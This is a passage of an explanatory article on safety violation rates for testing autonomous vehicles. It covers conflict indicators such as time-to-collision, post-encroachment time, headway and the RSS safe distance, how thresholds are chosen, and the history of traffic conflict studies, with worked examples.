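# Safety violation rate as a metric for autonomous vehicle interaction: definitions, thresholds and small real-world samples

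## What a safety violation rate measures

A safety violation rate measures how often a vehicle breaks a safety limit. Researchers and developers use it to judge automated vehicles because a test normally produces too few collisions to use instead. In its simplest form, it is the share of recorded encounters in which the vehicle and another road user came closer than a limit the testers set beforehand. A typical limit is a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds. TTC is the time left until two road users collide if both keep moving as they are.

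The arithmetic is a single division. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding what goes above the line and what goes below it.

### The terms

An encounter is an episode in which two road users must adjust to each other to avoid occupying the same space at the same time. A car turning left across the path of an oncoming car has an encounter with it, but two cars passing in their own lanes do not. Some studies count pairs more broadly. *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2023) analysed every pair of road users that its software tracked at the same moment, whether or not they had to adjust to each other. In contrast, the system in *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) searches hours of traffic-camera video and discards pairs that are only in view together. Counting every tracked pair makes the denominator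 much larger, so the same traffic produces a lower rate.

A sequence is the recording of one encounter in a test, and it is the unit of the count. A safety violation is an encounter that breaks a safety limit stated in advance, with or without contact. If *N* sequences contain *V* violations, then

$$\text{safety violation rate} = \frac{V}{N}.$$

The rate includes violations regardless of who is at fault. If a human driver cuts in and the gap shrinks below the limit, the encounter counts as a violation even if the automated vehicle did everything right.

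Most limits apply to a conflict indicator, such as time to collision (TTC), which is computed from the two trajectories and measures how close the encounter came to a collision. A near miss is an encounter whose indicator passes a severity threshold but which ends without contact. A count of TTC limit violations therefore includes both near misses and collisions, unless the testers separate them.

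Older work often defines a near miss by what the driver did rather than by the size of the gap. Zegeer and Deen's *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety* defines it as a collision barely avoided by a last-second movement or stop. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which Davis, Hourdos and Xiong quote in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, counted a near-crash when the situation required a manoeuvre close to the limits of the vehicle's capabilities. Neither definition includes two cars that pass within a hand's width of each other when nobody brakes or needs to, but an indicator based on the distance or time between the cars would.

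Exposure is the amount of driving over which someone counts events, in sequences, hours or miles. Zegeer and Deen's traffic counts at an intersection in Lexington, Kentucky, on two days in 1977 illustrate its use. On one approach, the number of conflicts rose 23%, from 566 on the first day to 695 on the second. Traffic grew by almost the same proportion, so the rate hardly changed, going from 91.9 to 92.5 conflicts per 1,000 vehicles, though someone who saw only the raw counts might have looked for a new hazard.

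### A hypothetical test with 36 sequences

Suppose a team drives a test vehicle on the road and records 36 sequences with human-driven cars. The team has set a time-to-collision (TTC) limit of 1.5 seconds in advance, and the TTC doesn't fall below it in any of the sequences. The team reports a safety violation rate of 0%. Small real-vehicle trials can easily produce a result like this.

The division is correct. The trouble starts with what a reader is likely to make of the number.

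The 0% violation rate describes only the 36 recordings, though it is easily mistaken for a property of the vehicle. A single violation would have raised it to 2.8%, the smallest nonzero rate possible with 36 recordings. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 8%, which is the highest rate that the observations do not rule out at 95% confidence.

Dangerous interactions can also occur in a sample with a violation rate of 0%. The rate records only whether TTC fell below the limit, so a sequence whose lowest TTC was 1.6 seconds counts the same as one in which it never fell below 10 seconds, though most passengers would have noticed the difference. TTC is defined only while two road users are on a collision course, so when a car crosses just behind another, there may be no TTC value to compare with the limit.

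The 0% figure also does not show that the vehicle is safer than a human driver or that it will not crash. The hypothetical team did not measure human drivers in the same 36 situations, who might also have scored 0%. The team also recorded nothing about pedestrians, cyclists, or encounters harder than the ones in its sample.

### One name, several counts

A reader of a safety violation rate has to find out what counted as a violation. Four recent works, all reporting simulated driving, show how widely definitions can differ. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for traffic situations in which driving software fails. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shekar and Arab, 2025) uses a language model to generate dangerous scenarios and runs them in simulation. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat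 and colleagues, 2025) simulates lane changes between two drivers who may or may not signal their intentions. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes roadside equipment that monitors a junction and overrides automated vehicles that are about to get into danger.

| Work | What counts | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Collision with another vehicle, crossing a solid lane marking, running a red light, or standing still for more than 15 seconds with a feasible path ahead | About 18% to 38% of test cases |
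| Shekar and Arab | TTC below 1.2 seconds | 342 occurrences in 1,024 runs, given as 33.4% |
| Bitar and colleagues | Time headway below half a second at any point, under the name "near miss"; crashes counted separately | 0.08% to 0.63% of interactions, depending on the group |
| Wang and colleagues | Hazards of four kinds: collision, failure to stop at a signal, deadlock, stalling | 87.8% fewer safety violations with the system on |

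Liang and colleagues' definition combines danger, broken traffic rules and failure to make progress. A vehicle can cross a solid line or run a red light on an empty road. Standing still for 15 seconds may annoy the driver behind, but it doesn't bring the vehicle closer to anyone. Wang and colleagues also include deadlock, in which vehicles wait for one another in a circle and none can move. These criteria help in debugging driving software, since a car that never enters the junction is useless, but they make the violation rate a poor measure of how closely the car approaches other people.

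TTC and headway both measure closeness, but they identify different encounters. Time headway is the time a following vehicle needs, at its present speed, to reach the leading vehicle's current position. If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 8 metres apart, the headway is 0.4 seconds, which Bitar and colleagues count as a near miss. Shekar and Arab would count no violation, because the gap is not closing and so there is no TTC. If a car at the same speed is 22 metres from a stationary one, the headway and TTC are both 1.1 seconds, which is below the TTC limit but not the headway limit. A headway count suits the lane-change simulations because some of the simulated drivers deliberately tailgate a car that has pushed in.

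These definitions could give different rates for the same 36 hypothetical sequences. If the test vehicle sat for 20 seconds at a clear junction in one sequence, the rate would be 0% under the TTC limit and 2.8% under the rules of Liang and colleagues. If it also followed a human-driven car at 0.4 seconds' headway in two other sequences, counting headway violations would give 5.6%.

The denominators differ as well. Bitar and colleagues simulate interactions between exactly two vehicles, so each sequence contains roughly one encounter. Each of Liang and colleagues' test cases contains 20 other road users, any of which may be involved in a violation, so the share of cases with at least one violation will be higher than the share of single encounters with one. The violations that Liang and colleagues can count also vary by map. Two of the four maps have no traffic lights in the version for Apollo,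 one of the driving systems tested, so Apollo could not run a red light there. Apollo has the lowest rates on those two maps, but the missing lights make its rates harder to compare with those of the other systems.

It is doubtful whether the percentage Shekar and Arab published is a share of runs. They divide 342 occurrences by 1,024 runs, which gives the share of runs with a violation only if no run contributed more than one occurrence. Some runs appear to have contributed more. The lowest TTC per run has a mean of 3.42 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.15 seconds. If those figures cover all the runs, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality implies that at most about 21% of runs fell below the 1.2-second limit, compared with the published figure of about a third. The data may also contain errors, since one row of their results lists a collision next to a minimum distance of 30 metres.

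The meaning of a violation rate also depends on the purpose of the test. Liang and colleagues steer the surrounding traffic to provoke failures, so for them a higher rate is a success because the tool has found more faults. Their 18% to 38% does not estimate how the same software would perform in ordinary traffic. The 87.8% from Wang and colleagues is a reduction, not a rate, and cannot be compared with the other figures without the initial number of violations.

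The lane-change simulations also show why researchers count near misses. When both simulated drivers knew each other's characteristics, Bitar and colleagues recorded no crashes, so crash counts could not have been used to compare signalling policies. Near misses did differ, falling from 0.44% of interactions without communication to 0.08% when the joining driver was free to choose whether to signal.

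### Where the idea came from

Traffic engineers faced a shortage of crash data long before anyone tested automated cars. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) explains that accidents at any one place are rare, that official records contain only an unrepresentative share of them, and that the place has often changed by the time there are enough accidents for statistics. In Zegeer and Deen's Kentucky figures, for 60 intersections with an average of 11.1 accidents a year, a forecast from one year's number to the next had a 95% margin of plus or minus 10.9. Of 208 locations marked as hazardous from accident data, 99 were on the list by chance. Inspection showed that they needed no improvement, and their accident numbers dropped to normal the following year.

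In 1967 Perkins and Harris of General Motors drew up the first formal procedure for counting traffic conflicts, in which observers at intersections noted evasive actions such as braking and swerving. Brake lights were a crude signal because they also come on when drivers slow down normally. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed measuring danger by the time remaining until two vehicles collide (time to collision, or TTC), and used the lowest value in an encounter to measure how close it had come to a collision. Conflict studies began at Lund in Sweden in 1973; according to *An Updating of the Use and Further Development of the Traffic Conflicts*, they rested on the hypothesis that conflicts of a certain seriousness have a distinct relation to accidents. The standard text of the Swedish technique is Hydén (1987), *The development of a method for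 traffic safety evaluation*. The technique uses the TTC at the moment a road user starts to evade, rather than its lowest value. A workshop in Oslo had agreed in 1977 to define a conflict in general terms as an approach so close that "a collision is imminent if their movements remain unchanged", but it did not agree on how to count conflicts. Grayson and colleagues report that when teams from nine countries watched the same three intersections in Malmö in 1983, some estimated TTC, others judged the intensity of evasive action, and the Swedish team tried out four different scales.

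### Three questions about a reported rate

The disagreement has persisted since the days when observers recorded violations by hand, and a percentage alone is still of little use. Interpreting one requires answers to three questions.

A description of a safety violation rate has to include the indicator, its limit, and the unit in the denominator. "No TTC below 1.5 seconds in 36 sequences with human-driven cars" is a usable description of the hypothetical result because it includes all three, while "0%" omits them.

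The reliability of a safety violation rate depends on the number of sequences and on how the testers obtained them, since 36 easy encounters and 36 hard ones produce the same denominator.

Estimating a collision rate from a violation rate also requires the share of violations that end in contact. A test with no violations provides no data for estimating that share.

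## Choosing and computing the conflict indicator

A conflict indicator is a number computed from two recorded trajectories. Most indicators also require an assumption about how the two road users would have moved next. Time-to-collision (TTC) assumes that both keep their current speed and direction. Other indicators assume that the car in front brakes hard, and a few use only the recorded movements. Suppose a car travelling at $v_F = 15$ metres per second (54 km/h) follows another travelling at $v_L = 10$ metres per second (36 km/h) in the same lane, with a gap of $D = 20$ metres between the follower's front bumper and the leader's rear bumper.

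### Time-to-collision

For two cars in one lane, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{D}{v_F - v_L} \qquad \text{if } v_F > v_L.$$

In the example, TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*. If each car keeps its speed and heading on a straight lane, its position after *t* seconds is its present position plus its speed times *t*. TTC is the value of *t* at which the gap reaches zero.

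The gap must be measured from bumper to bumper, but some traffic recordings give only the centre point of each vehicle. *Ozone* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that converts recordings from many sources, including some of this kind, to one format. If both cars in the example are 4.5 metres long, their centres are 24.5 metres apart. Using that distance without subtracting half of each car's length gives a TTC of 4.9 seconds instead of 4.

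TTC has a value at every moment while the cars are closing, but a violation rate classifies each encounter only once, as a violation or not. The usual solution, from Hayward, is to take the lowest value in the encounter. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of several dozen indicators, also lists means, sums and quantiles, and concludes that no way of combining the values is best for every purpose. The 4 seconds in the example is the value at one moment. If neither car changes speed, TTC drops by one second every second, so the lowest value depends on what the follower does next.

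### Required deceleration

TTC does not show how hard it would be to avoid the collision. Required deceleration does. It is the constant braking with which the follower would just avoid touching the leader:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_F - v_L)^2}{2D}.$$

In the example this is 25 / 40, or about 0.6 m/s², which is very gentle braking. The formula equals half the closing speed divided by TTC, so at a given TTC the required braking increases with closing speed. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, the follower must brake at 1.7 m/s² if the closing speed is 5 m/s, and at 6.7 m/s², which is an emergency stop, if it is 20 m/s.

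The 2 in the formula is there because the closing speed falls steadily while the follower brakes. It averages 2.5 metres per second in the example, so the follower has 8 seconds in which to lose 5 metres per second. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios*, print the formula without the 2, which gives 1.25 m/s². This does no harm in their own study, where they compare pairs of values by their ratio and the missing factor cancels. In a violation count it would matter, because combining their formula with a limit meant for the usual one has the same effect as halving the limit. (The larger number does have a meaning of its own. It is the braking at which TTC stops falling.)

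Required deceleration assumes that the leader keeps its speed and that the follower brakes immediately. If the leader is already braking at 1 m/s², the follower needs 1.6 m/s² instead of 0.6, provided the two speeds match before the leader stops. Anyone computing the indicator therefore has to state whether the formula includes the leader's braking.

### Equal speeds and time headway

If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the closing speed is zero, so time to collision (TTC) is infinite and required deceleration is zero, whether the gap is 2 or 20 metres.

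A 2-metre gap at that speed is dangerous. Suppose the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does the same half a second later. In that half second, the gap shrinks to 1 metre and the closing speed rises to 4 m/s. The cars collide 0.75 seconds after the leader starts braking. Yet a test vehicle could follow this closely for an hour without a TTC violation, as long as nobody in front braked.

Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal use the inverse of TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap, because it always has a value and so can be compared and averaged across encounters. It is 0.25 per second in the worked example and negative when the gap is growing. At equal speeds it is zero whatever the gap, so, like TTC, it can't distinguish a short gap from a long one.

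Time headway does detect close following:

$$\text{headway} = \frac{D}{v_F}.$$

The worked example has a headway of 1.3 seconds, and the 2-metre gap has one of 0.13 seconds. However, headway does not account for the leader's speed. A follower travelling at 15 metres per second with a 20-metre gap has a headway of 1.3 seconds whether the car ahead is moving at the same speed or standing still. If the car ahead is standing still, the follower would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

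### Time spent below a TTC limit

The lowest TTC says nothing about how long the danger lasted. Time exposed TTC, usually shortened to TET, is the total time for which TTC stayed at or below a limit $\tau$. A related indicator, time integrated TTC or TIT, also takes into account how far below the limit it went:

$$\text{TET} = \int \mathbf{1}[\text{TTC}(t) \le \tau]\,dt, \qquad \text{TIT} = \int \max(\tau - \text{TTC}(t),\, 0)\,dt.$$

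Suppose the follower in the example is slow to notice the leader and starts braking at 4 m/s² only after 3 seconds. The gap is then 5 metres and TTC is 1 second. TTC has already been below the hypothetical test's 1.5-second limit for half a second. It falls to 0.97 seconds, then rises back above the limit 0.9 seconds after braking began. TET is 1.4 seconds and TIT is about 0.5 s². In another encounter, TTC might drop to 0.97 seconds for only an instant, and the lowest value alone would not distinguish the two.

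Using TET instead of the lowest TTC does not change the violation rate unless TET has its own limit, because TET is above zero in the same encounters in which the lowest TTC is below the TTC limit. TET also misses the same conflicts as TTC, because it adds no time while TTC is infinite.

### The minimum safe distance of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a set of rules that interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. For car following, they specify the minimum gap the follower needs to avoid a collision even if the leader suddenly brakes hard.

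The calculation allows for a bad case on both sides. The leader brakes at up to $b_L$. The follower takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and during that time it may even be accelerating at up to $a$. After that it brakes at no less than $b_F$ until it stops. The minimum safe distance is the follower's total travel minus the leader's braking distance:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}\right\}.$$

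The worked example assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, and braking of 4 m/s² by the follower and 8 m/s² by the leader. The four terms give a minimum gap of 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 metres. The actual gap is 20 metres, so the encounter violates RSS by 13.5 metres despite a comfortable TTC of 4 seconds.

A violation means that if the leader had braked at 8 m/s², the follower could not have avoided a crash by braking at 4 m/s², not that a crash was about to happen. The follower would have needed to brake at 6.9 m/s², which a car in good condition on a dry road can manage.

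The result depends heavily on the four parameters. If the follower can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance falls to 17.5 metres and the same 20-metre gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the parameters as assumptions that drivers may make about one another, and argue that regulators should set them. They also point out that too much caution would stop traffic from flowing normally. If $b_L$ is infinite, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the minimum in the example rises to nearly 40 metres.

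*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a built-in threshold as an advantage of distance-based indicators over TTC, which needs a separately chosen limit. For RSS this is only a partial advantage, because the threshold depends on parameters that someone still has to choose, and readers are less likely to notice that choice.

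A simpler relative of the RSS distance is the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD). It is the gap that would remain if both cars braked equally hard to a stop, with the follower reacting late. With braking $b$ and a reaction time $t_R$,

$$\text{PICUD} = \frac{v_L^2 - v_F^2}{2b} + D - v_F\,t_R.$$

A negative value means a collision. The table uses the braking deceleration of 3.3 m/s² and the reaction time of 1 second that Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal set.

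| Indicator | 15 m/s behind 10 m/s, 20 m gap | Both at 15 m/s, 2 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4 s | infinite |
| Required deceleration | 0.6 m/s² | 0 |
| Time headway | 1.3 s | 0.13 s |
| PICUD | −13.9 m | −13.0 m |
| RSS minimum distance | 33.5 m | 25.7 m |

RSS has other formulas for other situations. When two cars approach each other head-on, the formula adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. At 15 and 10 metres per second, with both cars braking at 4 m/s² and the other parameters unchanged, the minimum distance is about 60 metres. On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too small, so overtaking in the next lane is not a violation. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* notes that RSS does not cover some cases, including certain braking manoeuvres, changing road surfaces and slopes, and perception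 errors.

### Two-dimensional TTC

The formulas so far place both vehicles on one line. At a junction or during a lane change they move in a plane, and their size and orientation matter. Two-dimensional TTC is the earliest time at which the predicted outlines of the two road users overlap:

$$\text{TTC}_{2D} = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : B_1(t) \cap B_2(t) \neq \emptyset\,\},$$

where $B_1(t)$ and $B_2(t)$ are the areas that the two would cover after *t* seconds. If the outlines never overlap, the value is infinite.

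Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, approach a crossroads at right angles, both at 10 metres per second. Their centres are 30 and 34 metres from the point where their paths cross. The nearer car's body will cover part of the other's path from 2.7 to 3.3 seconds from now. The front of the other car will arrive after 3.1 seconds and hit it, so the two-dimensional TTC is 3.1 seconds. If both cars were treated as points, TTC would be infinite because they would pass the crossing point 0.4 seconds apart.

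Li and colleagues also use a model that predicts curved paths for turning cars by assuming that each vehicle keeps its current steering angle and acceleration. Such models usually have no simple formula for TTC, so a computer has to search for the first moment the vehicles overlap. In their simulations, one-dimensional TTC differed from a three-dimensional version, which includes slopes, by about 20% for values below 1.5 seconds and by as much as 300% for larger ones. A 20% error could turn a true value of 1.4 seconds into 1.7, and a violation of the 1.5-second limit would go uncounted.

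Two-dimensional TTC needs more data than the simple version because it uses the length, width and heading of every road user at every moment. Zheng and colleagues estimate missing values from vehicle type and direction of travel, but they had to leave a Japanese expressway dataset out of their conflict statistics because its records contained too little about vehicle shape.

Their platform also contains a reconstructed sideswipe between two cars in a roundabout, which shows that TTC can be a poor estimate of the time left before a collision. Two-dimensional TTC fell below 5 seconds when the collision was still 6.8 seconds away. The prediction was early because it assumed steady motion, whereas cars in a roundabout keep turning and changing speed.

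The main weakness of two-dimensional TTC is that it can miss close calls. If the farther car at the crossroads starts at 38 metres instead of 34, it reaches the other car's path 0.17 seconds after that car has left it. Two-dimensional TTC is infinite throughout because the cars never overlap.

### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the indicator for that kind of miss. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the other entering it:

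$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{entry},2} - t_{\text{exit},1}.$$

For the two cars at the crossroads, PET is 0.17 seconds. PET requires no assumptions about motion because both times are observed, but this also means it can't be computed until the encounter is over. While the second car is still approaching, it may brake, speed up or turn off, so its entry time is not yet known. PET can therefore be used to compute a violation rate from recordings, but not to warn the vehicle during the encounter.

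Some indicators predict PET instead. Gap time is the time between the first road user leaving the area and the second arriving, with the arrival estimated from the second road user's current speed. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) describes it as an online prediction of PET. A more general version, predictive encroachment time, extrapolates both paths and takes the difference between the two arrival times where they cross.

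Published values do not always distinguish PET from gap time. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports tests with pedestrians and an automated vehicle on a fixed track. It calculates PET as the vehicle's distance when the pedestrian left its path, divided by the vehicle's speed at that moment. By the definitions above, that is a gap time. If the vehicle is 10 metres away and travelling at 5 metres per second, the result is 2 seconds. If it is also braking at 1 m/s², it arrives after 2.8 seconds, so the observed PET is 0.8 seconds longer than the calculated value.

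PET also depends on the size of the shared area. In the crossroads example, it is 0.17 seconds for the 1.8-metre square where the two car bodies would cross. With a 3.5-metre square, about the width of a lane, the first car leaves just as the second enters, so PET is zero. Two teams can therefore report different values from the same recording, and readers can't compare those values unless both teams state how they drew the area.

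PET misses encounters in which somebody gives way at the last moment. A car that brakes violently for a pedestrian, stops a metre short and drives on once the pedestrian has reached the pavement may have a PET of several seconds. If the pedestrian is the one who stops and never crosses, PET is undefined. PET also doesn't account for speed, so half a second between two cars counts the same at walking pace as at 80 km/h.

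### Matching the indicator to the encounter

*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) assigns required deceleration to rear-end conflicts, TTC to rear-end conflicts and sideswipes, and predicted PET to crossing paths. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, reaches similar conclusions and recommends two-dimensional TTC for crossing, turning and changing lanes. Since every indicator misses some conflicts, it makes sense to pair each one with another that detects them.

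| Encounter | Main indicator | What it misses | Indicator to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | TTC | Close following at equal speeds | Time headway or RSS distance |
| Merging | Two-dimensional TTC, to the car ahead and the car behind | Cutting in at equal speed with little room | Time headway or RSS distance of the car behind |
| Crossing paths | PET | Hard braking or stopping before the shared area | Two-dimensional TTC |
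| Pedestrians | Two-dimensional TTC | A pedestrian who clears the path just in time | PET |

For stop-and-go traffic, Salah and colleagues suggest a modified TTC that uses both cars' current speeds and assumes their accelerations stay constant. If the leader in the worked example is braking at 1 m/s², the modified value is 3.1 seconds instead of 4. The modified value jumps whenever the measured acceleration does, so it needs smooth data.

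A merging car can conflict with the car behind it as well as the car ahead. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal studied 199 lane changes on a Californian freeway in which a car moved into the space between two others. In 156 of them, the merging car was on a collision course with only the car behind, and in 32 with only the car ahead. A test vehicle that computes TTC only to the car in front would miss most of these conflicts. TTC also misses a close cut-in at equal speed. If a car moves into a lane 5 metres ahead of another, both at 15 metres per second, TTC is infinite, but the car behind has a headway of a third of a second.

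Unlike cars, pedestrians can stop or turn within a step. On the fixed track, TTC was useful because it had a value even when a pedestrian walked towards the vehicle's path and stopped short of it. TTC had no value when the two were not on a collision course, but PET can be used in those cases if the pedestrian crossed. In traffic with many vehicles, a pedestrian has a separate TTC to each vehicle. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) computes nine such values at every time step from the outlines of the road users. A violation count would normally use the lowest value.

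Another indicator for pedestrian crossings, the proportion of stopping distance, shows whether the vehicle could still have stopped. It is the distance to the crossing divided by $v^2/(2b)$, the shortest distance in which a vehicle with speed $v$ and deceleration $b$ can stop. At 10 m/s and 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 metres. If a pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is 10 metres away, the ratio is 0.8, and the vehicle cannot stop in time without braking harder than 4 m/s².

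### How close it came, or whether it could have stopped

TTC, PET and required deceleration describe how close an encounter came to a collision, while the RSS distance and the proportion of stopping distance describe whether the vehicle kept enough distance to stop. The two types of indicator are easy to confuse because violations of both are reported as the same kind of percentage.

In the worked encounter, the leader did not brake and the follower had 4 seconds to react, so the encounter looks minor when measured by closeness. Stopping distance shows that the follower was relying on the leader not to brake hard. Drivers who do this usually avoid a collision, as the follower did here, but a vehicle that always drives this way will eventually follow a leader that brakes hard.

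TTC can also indicate a violation when RSS does not. A car moving at 5 m/s, 7.3 metres behind the last vehicle in a stationary queue, has a TTC of 1.46 seconds, which violates the 1.5-second limit. The RSS minimum with the same parameters as before is 7.25 metres, so the car is still at a safe distance under RSS. It needs to brake at only 1.7 m/s² to stop in time, as drivers routinely do when they approach a red light.

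Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower never hits the leader from behind if it responds properly whenever the gap falls below their safe distance, provided that the leader does not reverse or brake harder than $b_L$. A proper response means braking at $b_F$ or more once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. A low TTC rate gives no such guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the response as well as the distance, so counting every short gap, including those that other drivers cause by cutting in, measures something different from counting only failures to respond.

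Indicators based on worst-case assumptions also raise alarms in encounters where the worst case does not occur. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a test track. One indicator predicted a collision within a short time, based on the assumption that the lead vehicle might brake at 6 m/s². The lead vehicle never braked at more than 1 m/s², and no collision occurred.

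The same study compared 33 indicators for car following, using recordings from German highways and more than 1,500 dangerous situations staged on a test track. For indicators with a numerical output, it checked whether two indicators agreed on which of two moments was more dangerous. For indicators with a yes-or-no output, it compared the outputs directly. The average agreement was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even TTC and modified TTC, which differ only in how they treat acceleration, reached no more than 0.67 on the highway data.

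Disagreement between indicators can change which vehicle looks safer. With a TTC limit of 3 seconds, one car in the track tests was unsafe in 15.3% of recorded moments and another in 3.8%. The criteria of UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping, reversed the order, with 4.4% for the first car and 5.7% for the second. These percentages are shares of moments, but rates per encounter could change in the same way. On the highway data, the UN criteria classed every moment above 60 km/h with a car ahead as unsafe. That result reflects the use of the rule outside its range more than the drivers' behavior.

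The hypothetical test with 36 sequences and no TTC below 1.5 seconds can have the same problem. Suppose nine of the sequences included a moment like the worked encounter, with 20 metres between a car at 15 metres per second and one at 10, and the gap was otherwise ample. The violation rate would be 0% by the TTC limit and 25% by the RSS distance. If the team then assumed that its vehicle can always brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the RSS rate would also fall to 0%, though the vehicle drove no differently.

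## Setting the threshold

Testers count violations by applying a threshold to a conflict indicator. Under a 1.5-second limit, an encounter with a lowest TTC of 1.49 seconds is a violation and one with 1.51 seconds is not, although a passenger could not tell them apart. Testers can adopt a limit that others have used, take a percentile of the values measured in human driving, calculate a limit from braking and reaction time, or fit a statistical model. These methods can give limits that differ by several seconds.

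### The 1.5-second convention

The 1.5-second limit in the hypothetical test is a convention. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives it as its example of a threshold set by engineering judgement. *PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit in a system that monitors junctions with roadside lidar (laser scanners), and traces the limit to the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a program from the US highway agency.

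The Federal Highway Administration wanted SSAM for assessing unbuilt road designs, which had no crashes to count, rather than for testing vehicles. The program reads vehicle trajectories from a traffic simulation and counts the conflicts in them, according to the agency's user manual, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008). An earlier report from the U.S. Department of Transportation had recommended TTC and PET for this purpose because broader measures, such as average speed, had a less credible connection with crash probability.

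An engineer who compares two simulated junctions applies the same limit to both, so the better design will often still rank higher if the limit is somewhat too high or too low. A violation rate for a single vehicle involves no such comparison, so an error in the limit can make the vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is. According to the manual, conflict measures correlate only "to some degree" with the number of past crashes at intersections. That correlation concerns locations rather than individual encounters, so it does not establish 1.5 seconds as the boundary between a safe encounter and a dangerous one.

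The maps in the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* use several colours to show how severe each event was. Crashes are red, conflicts with a time to collision (TTC) of up to half a second are orange, and milder conflicts are in other colours. A violation rate calculated at a single threshold leaves out these differences in severity.

### A percentile of human driving

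Testers can also record human drivers, find the lowest TTC in each encounter, and set the limit so that, say, 5% of the encounters fall below it. The human violation rate is then 5% by definition, and testers can compare the autonomous vehicle's rate with it. The University of Michigan's Mcity assessment also uses zones of behaviour based on human driving. The limit holds only for drivers and roads like the recorded ones, so a percentile from a quiet motorway would be a poor guide to a busy roundabout.

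Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes the use of a percentile in a related problem, deciding when a lane change has begun. In 90% of ordinary driving without lane changes, cars moved sideways at no more than 0.17 metres per second. The researchers then tested limits from 0.10 to 0.30 on real lane changes and chose 0.15, which was the most accurate despite some false alarms. They could check the limit because a recording shows whether the car ended up in the other lane, but nothing in a recording settles whether an encounter without contact was dangerous.

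Common behaviour can also be unsafe. Olleja and colleagues studied how often and how long drivers look away from the road while following another car, and used simulations to estimate the risk of a rear-end crash. Drivers 0.7 seconds behind the car ahead shortened their glances a little. Their estimated risk was about 25% lower than if they had looked away as they did at 3.1 seconds, but still much higher than at longer gaps. A headway limit based on a percentile of these drivers would allow close following because many people do it.

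### What braking and reaction time allow

A physical limit starts from the last moment at which a driver could still avoid contact. If the car ahead keeps its speed, a follower closing at $\Delta v$, with reaction time $t_R$ and braking $b$, needs a TTC of at least

$$\text{TTC}_{\min} = t_R + \frac{\Delta v}{2b}.$$

The first term covers the time before braking starts, and the second covers the braking itself. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the result is 1.3 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 2.25 seconds at 20 m/s. It equals 1.5 seconds only at 8 m/s (29 km/h).

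No single TTC threshold can mark the physical limit of braking at every closing speed. If a driver notices the danger at a TTC of 1.5 seconds and takes 1 second to start braking, a closing speed of 20 metres per second reduces the gap from 30 metres to 10 before braking begins. Avoiding a collision would then take a deceleration of 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can manage. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, with the same TTC and delay, braking at 5 m/s² is enough.

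The formula applies to the moment when the driver notices the danger. Once evasive action begins, which is when the Swedish conflict technique measures TTC, the reaction time is over and only the second term applies. In many encounters TTC reaches its minimum later, when the driver is already braking, so a minimum TTC below the formula's limit does not mean the driver could no longer avoid a collision.

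The limit also depends on the assumed reaction time. Al-Haideri and colleagues cite a typical human range of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Across that range, the limit rises from 1.1 to 1.8 seconds at a closing speed of 5 metres per second. An automated vehicle may react faster, but if every developer used its own vehicle's reaction time, the vehicle that reacts fastest would get the most lenient limit, and the violation rates would no longer be comparable.

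### How far the rate moves with the limit

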